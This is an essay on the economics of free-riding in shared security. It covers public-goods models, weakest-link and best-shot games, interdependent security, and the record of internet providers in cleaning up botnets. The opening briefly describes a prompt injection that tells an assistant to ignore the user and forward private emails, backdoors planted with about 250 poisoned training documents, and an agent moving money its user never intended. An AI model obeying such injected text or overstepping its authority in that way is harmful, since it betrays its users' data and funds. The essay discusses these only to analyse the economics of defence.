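# The free-rider problem in collective AI security: who should pay for shared defence

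## Why shared security is underpaid

An attacker can hide instructions in a web page for any AI assistant that summarises it, for example to ignore the user's request and forward private emails. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Suppose a company finds such an attack that works on its own assistant and, with small changes, would probably work on its competitors' assistants too. Somebody ought to reproduce the attack, find out which systems are vulnerable and warn the companies that run them. The company that found the attack is in the best position to do this, but most of the benefit would go to its competitors and their customers, so it has little reason to continue once it has fixed its own product.

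Collective AI security consists of duties like this one. Some arise because attackers target AI systems. They inject prompts, plant malicious content in the memory of an agent (an AI system that plans and carries out tasks through other software), or slip doctored documents into a model's training data. Other duties arise because attackers use AI systems as tools, for example to find and exploit flaws in ordinary software. Still others arise because a system can do harm without an attacker, as when an agent with access to a bank account moves money that its user never meant it to move.

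*Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a 2026 essay on the OECD's AI policy website that gives its authors' own views, deals mostly with attacks on models and agents. It cites 2025 work by the AI company Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, which found that as few as 250 malicious documents in training data could plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that the attacker can trigger later, in models of very different sizes. Someone who leaves such documents on the public web may reach several developers at once, and everyone who builds on their models, without breaking into anything. The essay concludes that no single country, company or institution can deal with such problems alone. Whether the parties who could help have any reason to do so is a separate question, which economists were studying long before AI security existed.

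### Public goods and free-riding

A public good is something from which nobody can practically exclude non-payers, and which one user's use does not diminish for others. A published warning about an attack comes close: any company can read it, and a hundred readers do not use it up. An external cost is harm from a party's choice that falls on others and so does not enter that party's reckoning. Internet providers know it from customers' infected computers, which do much of their damage to strangers. Shared defence is security work whose benefit reaches parties other than the one that pays for it, and free-riding is benefiting from shared defence while contributing less than one's share, or nothing. (What a fair share would be is a further question, and a harder one.)

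The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* gives three conditions under which the problem arises: what each member receives depends mainly on what the others contribute, each member gives up more by contributing than it gains from its own contribution, and one member's decision has little effect on anyone else's. Some members may then contribute while others benefit without contributing, so too little of the good is produced. Or nobody contributes and the good is not produced at all, which the encyclopedia describes as a free-rider problem without any free-riding. This second outcome is easy to overlook because, if no company publishes warnings, nobody can point to a company that reads them without writing any, and their absence may look like a lack of demand.

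Contributing can mean holding back from something profitable as well as spending money. A polluter contributes when it limits its emissions, and an AI developer would contribute if it delayed a product until it had fixed a weakness that mainly endangered outsiders.

A contribution to shared security has a cost *c* to the party that makes it and a benefit *b* to each party. A self-interested party contributes only if its own *b* exceeds *c*, but the group gains whenever the sum of everyone's *b* exceeds *c*. A contribution that costs more than its maker's benefit but less than the group's total benefit is therefore worth making, but will tend not to be made.

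In an invented example, ten firms can each spend 1 on a defence that is worth 0.3 to every firm, including the one that pays. A firm that pays loses 0.7 whatever the others do, so nobody pays. Yet each payment of 1 would give the group 3, and if all ten firms paid, each would receive 3, spend 1 and net 2. Even an agreement among all ten would be hard to sustain, because a firm that quietly stopped paying would net 2.7.

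Game theorists call this structure a prisoner's dilemma because each party does better by refusing, whatever the rest do, but everyone is worse off when all refuse. Not every free-rider problem fits that description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of policing. Someone who benefits from a police force funded by millions of people may prefer not to pay towards it, but might willingly join a local patrol if there were no police. So the value of a contribution can depend on how many others have already contributed, and it depends just as much on how the contributions combine.

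### Total effort, weakest link, best shot

In the ten-firm example the contributions add up, but the economist Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in 1983 that they often do not. He compared the sum with two other rules, and Hal Varian later applied all three to computer systems. Under total-effort security, protection depends on the sum of all contributions, as it might when many companies' testers search the same software for flaws. Under weakest-link security, it depends on the smallest contribution. If several firms' agents hold keys to one database, a thief needs to compromise only the most careless firm. Under best-shot security, it depends on the largest contribution. Microsoft's AI Red Team, for instance, has explored ways to detect models with backdoors, and once one team finds a method that works, everyone can use it.

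In *System Reliability and Free Riding*, Varian gives each party a value *v* for a working system and a cost *c* for each unit of effort. The probability *P* that the system works rises with combined effort, but each added unit raises it by less. Left to itself, a party adds effort until the next unit brings it no more than the unit costs, that is, until *v* × *P*′ = *c*, where *P*′ is the gain in probability from one more unit. A party with a higher ratio of benefit to cost, *v*/*c*, therefore stops at a higher level of effort. Under total effort, the party with the highest ratio does all the work and the rest free-ride, because when it stops, combined effort is already past the point where any of them would add more. Under the weakest-link rule, the party with the lowest ratio determines the outcome, since nobody gains by exceeding its effort. Under best shot, Varian again expects the party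 with the highest ratio to do all the work.

In a hypothetical example, Firm A values a working system at 10 and pays 1 per unit of effort, a value-to-cost ratio of 10. Firm B values the system at 4 but pays only 0.5 per unit, a ratio of 8. The chance of failure is e^(−x), where x is the firms' combined effort, so each further unit cuts the remaining risk by the same proportion.

| How effort combines | Reliability if each firm suits itself | Reliability that is best for both together |
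|---|---|---|
| Total effort | 90%: A does everything | 96.4%: B does everything |
| Weakest link | 87.5% at most: both stop where B stops | 89.3%: both do slightly more |
| Best shot | 90% if A pays, 87.5% if B pays | 96.4%: B pays |

The top row shows both defects that Varian identifies in total-effort security. There is too little effort, and the wrong firm makes it. A does the work because it has more at stake, although B could do it at half the price. If B took over and aimed at the joint optimum, the risk of failure would fall from 10% to under 4%, and spending from 2.3 to about 1.7. B would be worse off than as a free-rider, so it will not volunteer. But if A paid B 2 for the work, both would be better off, so the firm that does the work need not be the one that pays for it.

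The order in which the firms move also matters. If A can commit first and B can see what A has done, A's best choice is to do nothing. B then puts in its own 2.1 units, reliability falls to 87.5%, and A saves its money. A firm may therefore benefit from announcing early and credibly that it won't contribute to security. Varian proves more generally that, under total effort, letting parties move in turn never raises reliability and may lower it.

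The bottom row differs from Varian's account, which treats best shot as the same case as total effort. The two cases have the same optimum for the group, but the equivalence looks doubtful for the firms' own choices. Under best shot, a second contributor cannot add to the first one's effort and has to replace all of it with its own spending. If B is already spending 2.1 units, A would have to spend 2.3 to gain two and a half percentage points, which is not worthwhile for A. So either firm may end up paying, and it is no longer obvious which.

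### Assurance, and leaving it to someone else

Weakest-link security raises a different problem. Suppose each party's payoff is 3 times the lowest effort in the group, minus its own effort. If everyone puts in 5, each nets 10. A party that drops to 4 lowers the group's minimum and nets 8, while one that rises to 6 leaves the minimum unchanged and nets 9. No party can do better by changing its effort alone, which makes this a Nash equilibrium, and the same is true of every other common level of effort, including zero. A group can therefore remain at 10, where each party nets 20, or at zero, where each nets nothing.

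This is a problem of assurance, in which a party holds back because it doubts that the others will do their part. Holding back does not let it profit at their expense, but putting in 10 while another party puts in nothing leaves it at minus 10. In *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1985), a short correction to a diagram in his original article, Hirshleifer places the outcome at the highest level that all parties would accept. Varian agrees, partly because everyone prefers that level and partly because parties who move in turn and can see one another will reach it.

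That is reasonable for two neighbours but less convincing for a large group whose members cannot check on each other. If each of the others has a 5% chance of failing completely, an effort of 10 brings an expected gain of about 9 with ten parties, but an expected loss of about 3 with thirty. A conditional commitment, a promise to contribute that binds only if enough others also contribute, helps because it removes the risk of contributing alone.

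In the weakest-link case, Varian shows that when the parties are identical, the best possible equilibrium is also the best outcome for the group, however many parties there are. A gap between the two appears only when the parties differ. If all parties value security equally but face different costs, the best level of effort for the group depends on the average cost, while the actual level depends on the highest. Helping the party with the highest cost to meet it therefore does more than urging the others to try harder. The gap also tends to widen as the group grows, because a larger group is more likely to include a party with very high costs.

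Best-shot security has the opposite weakness, because each party hopes that another will pay. Suppose a defence costs a single payer 2 and is worth 3 to every party. Any party would gain by paying if it knew that nobody else would. If the parties cannot agree on who pays, and all reason alike, their behaviour can be modelled as a symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each pays with the same probability and is indifferent between paying and waiting. Paying yields 3 − 2 = 1 for certain. Waiting yields 3 if at least one of the others pays, and nothing otherwise. The expected payoffs are equal when there is a two-thirds chance that none of the others pays.

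With two parties, each therefore abstains with probability 2/3, and nobody pays with probability 4/9, or 44%. With ten, each abstains about 95.6% of the time, and the chance that nobody pays rises to 64%, even though the defence costs only 2 and would leave the ten parties 28 better off in total after that cost. These percentages are calculated from invented payoffs, not measured. Similarly, Cheng (2005) concludes in *Redundancy and Reliability* that assigning more people to a key workplace task that any one of them could do alone can make the system less reliable, because each may leave it to the others.

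Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, tested all three rules by having subjects contribute in turn with real stakes. The results strongly confirmed the predicted pattern, with the least free-riding under weakest link and the most under best shot. They start from the observation that people generally free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, and suggest that one reason may be that contributions do not always simply add up. So the models are probably better at predicting where free-riding will be worst than how severe it will be.

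### When a neighbour's carelessness cancels your own care

In the models so far, all parties share one outcome. Often, though, each party faces its own losses, and part of its risk comes from other parties. Kunreuther and Heal (2002) model such a case in *Interdependent Security*, where two airlines must decide whether to screen luggage. Screening stops bombs in bags that passengers check in with the airline itself, but not in bags transferred from the other airline, because there is no time to inspect those. The bomb that destroyed Pan Am flight 103 over Lockerbie in 1988 was in a transferred bag, which was checked in at Malta and which nobody inspected at Frankfurt or Heathrow.

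Their worked example uses deliberately large numbers. An airline that doesn't screen its own bags has a 0.2 probability of losing its plane to one of them. If its partner doesn't screen, a bag transferred from the partner destroys the plane with probability 0.1. Losing the plane costs 1,000 and screening costs 185. If the other airline screens, screening saves an expected 200, which is more than it costs. If the other airline doesn't, screening saves only 180, because a transferred bomb would sometimes have destroyed the plane anyway. Both airlines screening and neither screening are therefore both stable outcomes, since each airline does best by doing what the other does. Each pays 185 when both screen and expects to lose 280 when neither does.

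A small subsidy can be enough to get both airlines to screen. If one of them receives 6, its cost falls to 179, which is less than 180, so it will screen regardless of what its partner does. Seeing this, the partner screens too, at its own expense. The payment of 6 saves the pair 190. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the idea to groups whose members differ, and gives conditions under which a single firm, or a small coalition, can lead all the others to invest. Sometimes the firm with the most leverage is the one that exposes the others to the most risk. In practice, the difficulty must be identifying a firm with enough leverage beforehand, since leverage depends on costs and probabilities that the firms themselves may not know.

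Computer networks are a harder case than airlines because a virus, unlike a bomb, can go on to infect every machine it reaches. Kunreuther and Heal show that the incentive to protect one computer approaches zero as the number of unprotected machines around it grows. If the figures from the airline example apply and each unprotected neighbour independently passes on an infection with a probability of 0.1, protection worth 200 to an isolated computer is worth about 24 to one with twenty such neighbours.

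In ordinary free-riding, other people's contributions make a party less willing to pay, but here they make it more willing. Lelarge and Bolot (2008), in *A Local Mean Field Analysis of Security Investments in Networks*, help explain the difference with a model of infections that spread through a large random network. When protection is strong enough that a protected machine cannot catch anything from its neighbours, each new investor makes the network safer, so the remaining owners have less reason to invest and can free-ride. When protection stops direct attacks but not contagion, each owner gains more from investing as others invest, so investment by some owners can lead the rest to follow. Better technology may therefore turn a problem of assurance into one of free-riding, and Lelarge and Bolot find that improving the quality of a security product can reduce the number of people who adopt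 it.

Parties can also avoid paying for shared defence by limiting their own losses instead. In the security games of Grossklags, Christin and Chuang (2008), players choose between protecting themselves and insuring themselves, which means reducing what they lose if an attack succeeds, for example by keeping a backup. A backup benefits only its owner, so others can't free-ride on it. The same study includes a "weakest-target" game, in which attackers pick the least protected party. A firm can then become safer merely by being less vulnerable than another firm, and some of what it spends only moves the attack elsewhere.

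Attackers also respond to incentives. In a simple model with one defender and one attacker, Varian compares each side's cost per unit of effort with what that side stands to gain. If the defender has the lower ratio of cost to benefit, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep it away. If the attacker has the lower ratio, the defender must spend all it can and the attacks continue. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security* observes that automated and reusable prompt injections lower the attacker's costs. A large enough fall would give the attacker the lower ratio, and an attacker that had been deterred would begin attacking continually. The defender in this model also counts only its own benefit. If it counted everyone else's too, its ratio would be lower, and it might deter an attacker that it now has to fight. On this reading, free-riding can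 determine whether attacks happen at all, as well as weaken the defence against them.

### Large groups, large members and the cost of enforcement

David Hume had recognised by 1740 that large groups find it harder to cooperate than small ones. In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reproduces, he says that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow they share, because each knows the project will fail if he doesn't do his part. A thousand people will hardly manage it, since each looks for a pretext to leave the burden to the rest.

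The economist Mancur Olson turned this into a theory in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). In a large group, each member receives only a small part of the benefit its contribution produces, and nobody notices if it contributes nothing. Small groups do better, as do groups with one very large member, which may benefit enough to pay for the good alone. Olson concluded that in such groups the small exploit the great. If one firm in the ten-firm example is five times as exposed as the others, its contribution of 1 is worth 1.5 to it, so it pays. The other nine each gain 0.3 without paying, and the group still has only a tenth of the defence it would have if all ten paid.

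Olson's claim about group size fits total-effort security best. Varian finds that, in that case, a growing group of identical parties supplies the same amount of security while the amount worth supplying rises, so the shortfall keeps increasing. Under the weakest-link rule, identical parties need not have any shortfall.

According to Olson, a selective incentive can move a large group to act. This is a reward or penalty that depends on whether each party contributed. Trade unions used one when they offered insurance to their members. In the ten-firm example, any reward or penalty above 0.7 would be enough. A group of AI companies could, for instance, send early alerts about new attacks only to companies that report the attacks they face. But companies outside the group would not be warned, and where security depends on the weakest link, that would leave the group's members exposed too.

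Varian shows that, under total effort, a fine works if it falls on the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply and equals the loss that a failure would cause the others. Lawyers call this party the least-cost avoider, and in the example with firms A and B it is B. Where everyone must take care at once, making one party liable for all damage does not work, because the others, who can count on full compensation, have no reason to be careful. That case requires a negligence rule, under which a party pays only if it falls short of a set level of due care. More generally, Varian cautions that generous liability payments for system failures would attract many plaintiffs, each seeking as much compensation as possible.

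Fines, rewards and rules of due care all require somebody to monitor compliance. Enforcement costs the party that does it but benefits everyone, so each party would rather leave it to others. This is the same problem the penalties were meant to solve, and it is called the second-order free-rider problem. Suppose that checking on the ten firms and punishing defaulters costs 3. Enforcement would raise each firm's payoff from 0 to 2, a gain of 20 for the group, but a firm that enforced the rules alone would spend 3 to gain 2.

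One firm may have so much at stake that enforcement is worth the cost to it alone, or fines may cover the enforcer's expenses. Splitting the cost ten ways would reduce it to 0.3 each, but someone would have to collect the shares. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Thomas Hobbes's solution in *Leviathan* (1651) was a sovereign with enough power to make obedience the sensible choice for everyone. The encyclopedia also notes that people may all agree they need an enforcer and still fight over which one, because each candidate suits some of them better than others. AI companies and their attackers operate across borders, and no sovereign has authority over all of them. Any group of states that wanted one would first have to agree on who it should be.

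## Internet providers and infected customers: who could act and who did

Internet providers have faced a free-rider problem since at least the early 2000s. Some of their customers' computers attack other people, and often only the provider can identify the owners. Researchers have since counted infected machines by provider, so what providers said they were doing can be compared with what happened on their networks.

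### Why an infection may not bother the owner

A botnet is a network of computers that an attacker controls remotely through malicious software (malware), usually without the owners' knowledge. Attackers use botnets to send spam, host fake bank websites, generate false clicks on advertisements or overwhelm a website with traffic (a denial-of-service attack).

Most of the harm from an infected computer falls on strangers. According to SIDN, the organisation that runs the Dutch .nl domain, botnet software usually affects the computer so little that the owner doesn't notice it. Removing it takes time or money. Clayton (2011) points out in *Might Governments Clean-up Malware?* that if the malware isn't stealing the owner's data, leaving it alone makes little difference to their experience of the internet.

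Van Eeten and Bauer (2008), in *Economics of Malware*, think that owners have a reason to protect themselves that they do not see. Plenty of malware searches its host for passwords and bank details, and a machine open to other malware is open to this kind too. But even when owners lose money, their bank often reimburses them, so the loss again falls on somebody else.

### What a provider can do, and what it costs

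The provider first has to learn of the infection. Reports come from other providers, from researchers who have taken over a botnet's control channel, and from spam traps, which are unused mail addresses that therefore receive only spam. Trained staff at the provider's "abuse desk" handle these reports. A provider can also monitor its own traffic, but some European providers told van Eeten and Bauer that their lawyers read privacy law as restricting this. Outside reports cover only a small share of infected machines. One interviewee spoke of a "two percent rule" for the share that are reported and receive attention.

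A report of an infection gives the connection's IP address, the number that identifies it on the internet. No public directory links household addresses to names, and many addresses pass from one customer to another. Only the provider can match an address to a customer, because no one else has the records of who was using it at a given time.

Then the provider has to tell the customer. A medium-sized provider told van Eeten and Bauer that an outgoing call cost it €16 on average and an incoming one €8, with similar costs for e-mail, and other providers confirmed the range. People in the industry often claimed that a single conversation with a customer used up a year's profit from them. In the few figures Clayton could find, a support call cost $20 to $50 and the yearly profit per customer was $60 to $67, so he concluded that the claim was exaggerated, though not by much. An automatic message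 costs less, and the American provider Comcast began to show infected customers a warning in their web browser with a link to instructions.

Many customers cannot follow such instructions and expect their provider to help, particularly if the provider told them about the problem. But providers give support by phone and e-mail, which is a poor way to remove malware, so they tend to refer customers to online guides or to the shop that sold the computer. Comcast referred customers to a technician who charged $89.95. A provider in Luxembourg recommended a home visit that cost about $52.

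If the customer does nothing, the provider can quarantine the machine in a "walled garden", from which it can reach only security tools and software updates. A security officer who had set one up said it took "a server or two" and his own time, and he expected fewer calls because customers could solve the problem themselves. The Internet Governance Project's *ISP security performance and the cost of botnet mitigation* (2011) notes that a provider whose only option is to cut the connection altogether will wait for a more serious case before it acts.

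Finally, the provider can filter traffic without removing the infection. For example, it can block port 25, which computers use to send mail directly to other networks. One of van Eeten and Bauer's interviewees said that this cost nothing but took years to get approved because the business side did not want to inconvenience customers.

Each step a provider takes, from notifying the customer onwards, may also drive the customer away. New customers are expensive to win, and a customer who has been cut off can switch to a less strict competitor with the computer still infected. Some providers did not advertise that they isolated infected machines because they feared it would put off potential customers.

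### Why providers do something, but not much

Van Eeten and Bauer's study draws on 41 interviews with 57 professionals, conducted in 2007 across six legal jurisdictions. A UK House of Lords committee had just concluded that providers had no incentive to disconnect infected machines, because disconnected customers would ring the help line. Yet the providers in the study described substantial efforts to deal with infected machines, most of which began around 2003 without any regulation requiring them.

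Providers that acted did so mainly because of the cost of customer calls, which the committee had seen as an obstacle. Infections cause problems that lead customers to call, and the provider pays for those calls even if it ignores the infections. One medium-sized provider estimated that security-related support and abuse handling took 1–2% of its revenue. Pressure from other networks added to the cost. When some of them refused mail from one provider because of spam, 30,000 customers called.

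An internet provider can end up paying for its customers' security, as one did with virus filters for e-mail. It first sold the filter as an extra, but no more than 10% of customers would buy it. So it gave the filter to everyone at the existing subscription price, guessing that this would leave the company better off, though it admitted that it had not done the sums. In Olson's terms, the provider was the large member of the group, with enough at stake to pay for the others.

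Several things held providers back. Security spending counted against the current year's budget, while the savings were hard for managers to estimate. Some providers had already bought expensive equipment that did not do what the seller promised. Customers chose mainly on price and could hardly tell a secure provider from an insecure one. Some legal departments feared that closer monitoring would create liability.

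As a result, providers did enough to avoid trouble for themselves. They typically isolated tens of machines a day, or perhaps hundreds at the largest companies. A security officer at one large provider estimated that quarantining every infected customer would affect tens of thousands at any one time, and the business side would obviously not accept the cost of supporting them. Spyware that quietly copied data caused few complaints, so providers had little reason to look for it. Asghari (2010) concludes in the thesis *Botnet Mitigation and the Role of ISPs* that most providers act only against the most aggressive bots.

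The interviews are better evidence of providers' reasons than of how much they did. The interviewees worked for established companies and described their own conduct, and few gave figures that an outsider could check.

### Fifty providers and half the infections

One large provider with over four million customers said it contacted about 1,000 of them a month. A typical estimate at the time was that 5% of customers had infected machines, which for this provider would be 200,000 people. Phoning each of them once at €16 a call would cost €3.2 million, excluding the cost of handling return calls.

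Van Eeten, Bauer and colleagues, in *The Role of Internet Service Providers in Botnet Mitigation*, wanted evidence that was independent of providers' own accounts, so they used a spam trap that received 63 billion messages and connection attempts from about 138 million IP addresses between 2005 and 2008. Botnets sent an estimated 80–90% of all spam in those years, so an address that sent spam probably had at least one infected machine behind it. The researchers traced each address to a network and a country, then matched the networks to 200 providers that held most of the market in 40 countries.

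These 200 providers accounted for 63–69% of the world's spam-sending addresses. The top ten accounted for around 30% and the top 50 for over half, while the remaining 150 added only eight percentage points. The top 50 was also fairly stable, with 34 providers appearing in it in all four years.

Estimates of the total number of providers ran from 4,000 to 100,000, and getting that many companies to cooperate would have been close to hopeless. But a government can find and negotiate with a few dozen well-known companies. It also helps that botnets, at least when they send spam, are closer to the total-effort case than to the weakest-link case. Every machine a provider cleans is one fewer for the attacker, even if a disreputable provider elsewhere does nothing. Van Eeten and colleagues warn that this is not true of all online crime. Criminals who need to host a website, for instance, can look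 for the most tolerant company.

Providers of similar size typically differed by a factor of a hundred in the number of infected machines on their networks. Even within one country, such as Germany or the United States, they differed at least tenfold. Since those companies faced the same laws and market, the researchers inferred that providers have considerable freedom to decide how much to do about infections.

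Together, the factors in the main statistical model explained only about 36% of the variation in infections per subscriber. Larger providers had slightly fewer infections per subscriber than small ones, contrary to what many in the industry believed, and cable companies had fewer than providers that used telephone lines. The researchers speculate that both groups had more automation. This fits the Internet Governance Project's argument that, once a provider has paid for the equipment, automation lets the same staff contact and quarantine more customers. Revenue per customer made no difference. Software piracy was associated with more infections and education with fewer, though neither result held in every analysis.

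Providers' choices may not explain all of the other 64%. Attackers may have favoured some networks, and the method misses some infections. When a provider blocks port 25, its infected machines can no longer reach the spam trap directly, so the provider looks cleaner than it is. In various cases the machines soon began sending spam through the provider's own mail servers, and spam returned to its earlier level within about a month. To check for such distortions, the researchers repeated their analyses with spam volume and with daily averages, and the main patterns remained. A hundredfold gap is so wide that much of it would probably remain even with better measurement.

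### Whom to oblige: a simulation

If a few networks matter most, a government might oblige only those to act. *Modeling Internet-Scale Policies for Cleaning up Malware* (Hofmeyr, Moore and colleagues, 2012) tested this idea on a simulated internet of 10,000 networks that grow, connect with one another and carry traffic. The share of infected machines varies by network and averages 10%. Each network sends out malicious traffic in proportion to how many infected machines it has. A network that intervenes removes 20% of the malicious traffic it filters.

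In the simulation, malicious traffic fell by more when only the 20 largest networks (0.2% of the total) intervened than when 3,000 networks chosen at random (30%) did. The size of the difference is striking, though its direction is unsurprising because the largest networks carry up to a million times as much traffic as the smallest.

It also matters what the networks filter. The table gives the results for the 20 largest.

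| Traffic that the 20 largest networks filter | Fall in malicious traffic reaching users | Who benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Sent by their own customers | about 10% | All networks about equally |
| Arriving for their own customers | about 10% | Only the networks that filter |
| Arriving for their own customers or passing through to others | about 27% | All networks, but mostly those that filter |

Filtering the traffic customers send out, which stands in for cleaning their machines, is almost purely shared defence, since a network that does nothing benefits about as much as one that filters. A network that filters incoming traffic keeps more of the benefit, so Hofmeyr and colleagues expect less free-riding there. An obligation is therefore most useful for cleaning up customers' machines, which providers have the least reason to do unasked.

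The largest companies in the two studies are not necessarily the same. Van Eeten and colleagues ranked providers by the number of infected addresses among their customers, which puts large consumer brands at the top. Hofmeyr and colleagues measured size by the number of links to other networks, which favours companies that carry traffic for others. A duty to notify customers would suit the companies on the first list, and a duty to filter passing traffic would suit those on the second.

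Hofmeyr and colleagues also warn that the benefit drops rapidly if fewer than three quarters of the largest networks take part, but their own figures look less alarming. Malicious traffic fell by 30% when all of the largest networks filtered it, by 27% when 80% of them did, and by 21% when 60% did. A coalition missing two fifths of its intended members would still achieve 70% of the full effect, which is encouraging for countries that cannot bind companies abroad.

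The model leaves out much that a regulator would need to know, including the cost of filtering. The paper also acknowledges that inspecting traffic may not be feasible on the powerful routers of the largest networks. The model keeps the number of infected machines fixed, so cleaning one computer never prevents the infection of another, which probably makes clean-up look less useful than it is. The 20% success rate is an assumption, loosely based on a Dutch survey in which providers had notified between 1% and 50% of infected customers.

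### Public schemes and what they achieved

By 2011 several countries had organised schemes that spread the work of dealing with infected customers, or part of its cost. These schemes usually collected reports of infected machines, passed them to the relevant internet providers and offered customers some help.

Germany's scheme, Botfrei, opened in 2010. The internet industry association eco ran it and the government paid part of the cost. Providers informed infected customers and could refer them to Botfrei's website, which had free removal tools, or to its call centre. This relieved providers of long support calls, their most expensive task. Japan had the Cyber Clean Center, which it later replaced with a programme called ACTIVE.

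Under government pressure, Australia's largest providers drew up a voluntary code that included contacting infected customers and filtering their connections. A separate initiative combined reports from many sources into a single feed for providers.

The largest Dutch providers, which together hold over 90% of the market, signed an agreement to notify and quarantine infected customers. Such agreements address providers' fear of losing customers, because if every large provider quarantines, all of them bear similar costs and a customer gains little by switching.

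The Dutch providers also lacked information about which customers were infected. They said they notified every customer they knew to be infected, but a survey found that they reached only about 10% of infected customers because each provider's list was incomplete. In response, they set up AbuseHUB, a clearing house that, according to Computable (2014), collects reports of infections, analyses and sorts them, and sends each member those that concern its network. *Evaluating the Impact of AbuseHUB on Botnet Mitigation* (Van Eeten, Lone and colleagues, 2016) lists nine providers among the founders, along with SIDN and the national research network. According to *Abuse Information Exchange*, a page by Ibuildings, which built the software, the Ministry of Economic Affairs provided a subsidy and SIDN a start-up contribution. SIDN (2013) expected members to save money because they would have fewer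 sources of reports to deal with. The Dutch state thus helped to pay for information but left customer support to the providers, whereas the German state helped to pay for that support.

Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten (2015), in *Post-Mortem of a Zombie*, tested whether such schemes sped up the removal of Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers from late 2008. Defenders had registered or blocked the web addresses that infected machines contacted for instructions, and the attackers eventually abandoned the botnet. The machines kept trying to reach those addresses, so the researchers could track their number in 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014. With the attackers gone, a fall in that number mostly reflected clean-up or the replacement of old computers.

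In the median country, the number of machines infected with Conficker fell by 37% a year. Countries with a national scheme (Australia, Germany, Ireland, Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands) showed no statistically significant advantage over the rest. Technological development and software piracy rates explained 78% of the variation in peak infection levels between countries, after allowing for how many people used vulnerable versions of Windows. In many countries Conficker disappeared more slowly than those versions did, which means the owners of infected machines were replacing their computers more slowly than other people.

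Asghari and colleagues considered two explanations that would have excused the schemes. One was that the infected machines were outside the providers' networks, but most of them were inside. The other was that the schemes had ignored Conficker, but participants in Germany and the Netherlands said that they had sent the data to providers. The providers may have decided that a botnet without a master was not worth the cost of calling customers. If so, they underestimated the risk, because around 15% of the addresses infected with GameOver Zeus, a more dangerous botnet, were also infected with Conficker. (The overlap was 6% when the researchers compared the addresses day by day.)

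This result should worry anyone who hopes that a website, a data feed and some public money will be enough. But a test on only six countries could easily miss a modest effect. The timing was also poor, because Conficker peaked around the end of 2010, before AbuseHUB existed, and eco's staff said that much of the German response had come before Botfrei opened. Providers also had least reason to deal with infections like Conficker, which had stopped causing complaints. The schemes may have done more against active botnets, but this study could not show that.

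There are also signs that determined providers can reduce infections. Finland's national computer emergency team, telecoms regulator and main providers have jointly run a notification and clean-up system since 2005, and the country has had consistently low infection rates. Two North American providers that notified their customers about Conficker also had relatively few infections at the peak, although some customers ignored repeated warnings and others were soon infected again. In the Netherlands, machines on consumer providers' networks were cleaned up faster than those on other networks, and these providers' share of Dutch Conficker infections fell from 72% in 2010 to 37% in 2013. These findings don't prove that the providers' efforts were the cause, but a comparison of whole countries would tend to hide such differences.

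### What a subsidised clean-up would cost

Clayton proposed that the government subsidise malware removal. A provider would notify the customer and recommend free tools. If these failed, a technician would clean the computer. The customer would pay about $30, which is high enough to discourage carelessness, and the government would pay the technician's company a flat amount for each case. Companies would bid for the contract.

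Clayton assumes that a clean-up costs $70, so a company would need $40 from the government. But the company could also sell products to these customers, who would just have had a security problem. He supposes that 5% would buy a new computer, at a profit of $100 each, and that half of the others would buy anti-virus software, at a profit of $42. Allowing for these sales and some later business, he estimates that the company would bid $11.05 per case. If 1% of computers need a clean-up each month and half of their owners use the scheme, the government pays for six cases a year per hundred computers, or about 66 cents per computer. Clayton compares this with the 92 cents per person that it costs to add fluoride to drinking water.

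The arithmetic contains a small slip. Clayton values later business at $4 per customer, which would give a bid of $9.05, and the published figure is correct only if the value is $2. Sales of other products affect the estimate far more. Without them the subsidy would be the full $40 and the yearly cost about $2.40 per computer, which is still modest. The estimate leaves out publicity, auditing and other overheads, as well as what providers spend on notifying customers. It also dates from a time when most infected machines were personal computers. The owner of an infected router or camera is unlikely to buy anti-virus software for it, so a company that cleaned such devices would have less to sell and would presumably ask the government for a larger subsidy.

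Botnets are still very large. In May 2026, police in The Hague and the Dutch National Cyber Security Centre said they had taken offline the Asocks botnet, which they said contained at least 17 million machines (NL Times, *NCSC and Dutch police disrupt global botnet controlled via Netherlands-based servers*, 2026). Taking a botnet offline separates the attacker from the machines but does not clean them. Nearly a million computers still had Conficker six years after defenders cut it off from its makers. Somebody would still have to contact the owners of the Asocks machines, and in most cases only their internet providers know who they are.

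## Should internet providers be liable for malware on their networks?

A law that made internet providers pay for damage they fail to prevent could give them a stronger reason to deal with infected computers. In *Holding Internet Service Providers Accountable*, Lichtman and Posner (2004) argue that providers should be liable, to some degree, when their subscribers release malicious code or carelessly let their computers spread it.

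Lawyers call this indirect liability, because one party is liable for harm that another causes. Employers are liable for accidents their drivers cause on the job, and some American states extend this liability to bars whose customers drink too much and then drive. Lichtman and Posner, both law professors, see no reason to make the internet an exception.

### The argument, premise by premise

Indirect liability is useful when the law cannot effectively reach the wrongdoer or when the parties cannot settle the matter by contract. If a delivery driver hits a pedestrian, for example, it makes little difference whether the law holds the driver or the employer liable, provided that the victim can identify the driver, and the driver can afford to pay and can bargain freely with the employer. The driver and employer will agree on whatever precautions are worth taking, such as a daily inspection of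 the van, and on who bears the remaining risk.

Attackers are usually beyond the reach of the law. They route their messages through many networks, and their programs often lie dormant until the source is hard to trace. By some estimates, prominent worms and viruses have caused billions of dollars in damage, far more than most individuals could pay. Prison deters too little if the police catch very few attackers, and juries hesitate to impose very long sentences for non-violent crimes.

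Lichtman and Posner acknowledge that the premise is weaker for the owners of infected computers. A victim could find them, and most could pay for their small share of the damage. But suing a household would often cost more than the victim would recover.

Contracts do not solve the problem, because the victim typically has no dealings with the owner of the infected machine or with the owner's provider. Providers do have contracts with one another to carry traffic, and each could promise to pay for harm from its own subscribers. Lichtman and Posner suspect that such promises would always be out of date, since every new kind of attack would reopen the question of who owes what. They admit it is still a puzzle why Microsoft, which had licences with a huge share of home users, did not make security updates a condition of using Windows.

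Providers that negotiate with each other will count only the losses they bear themselves, so a sceptic who infers that these obligations cost more than they are worth seems to be concluding too quickly. The blog Technology Liberation Front summarises a different reply from Eli Dourado, that informal institutions already enforce security among networks without much law.

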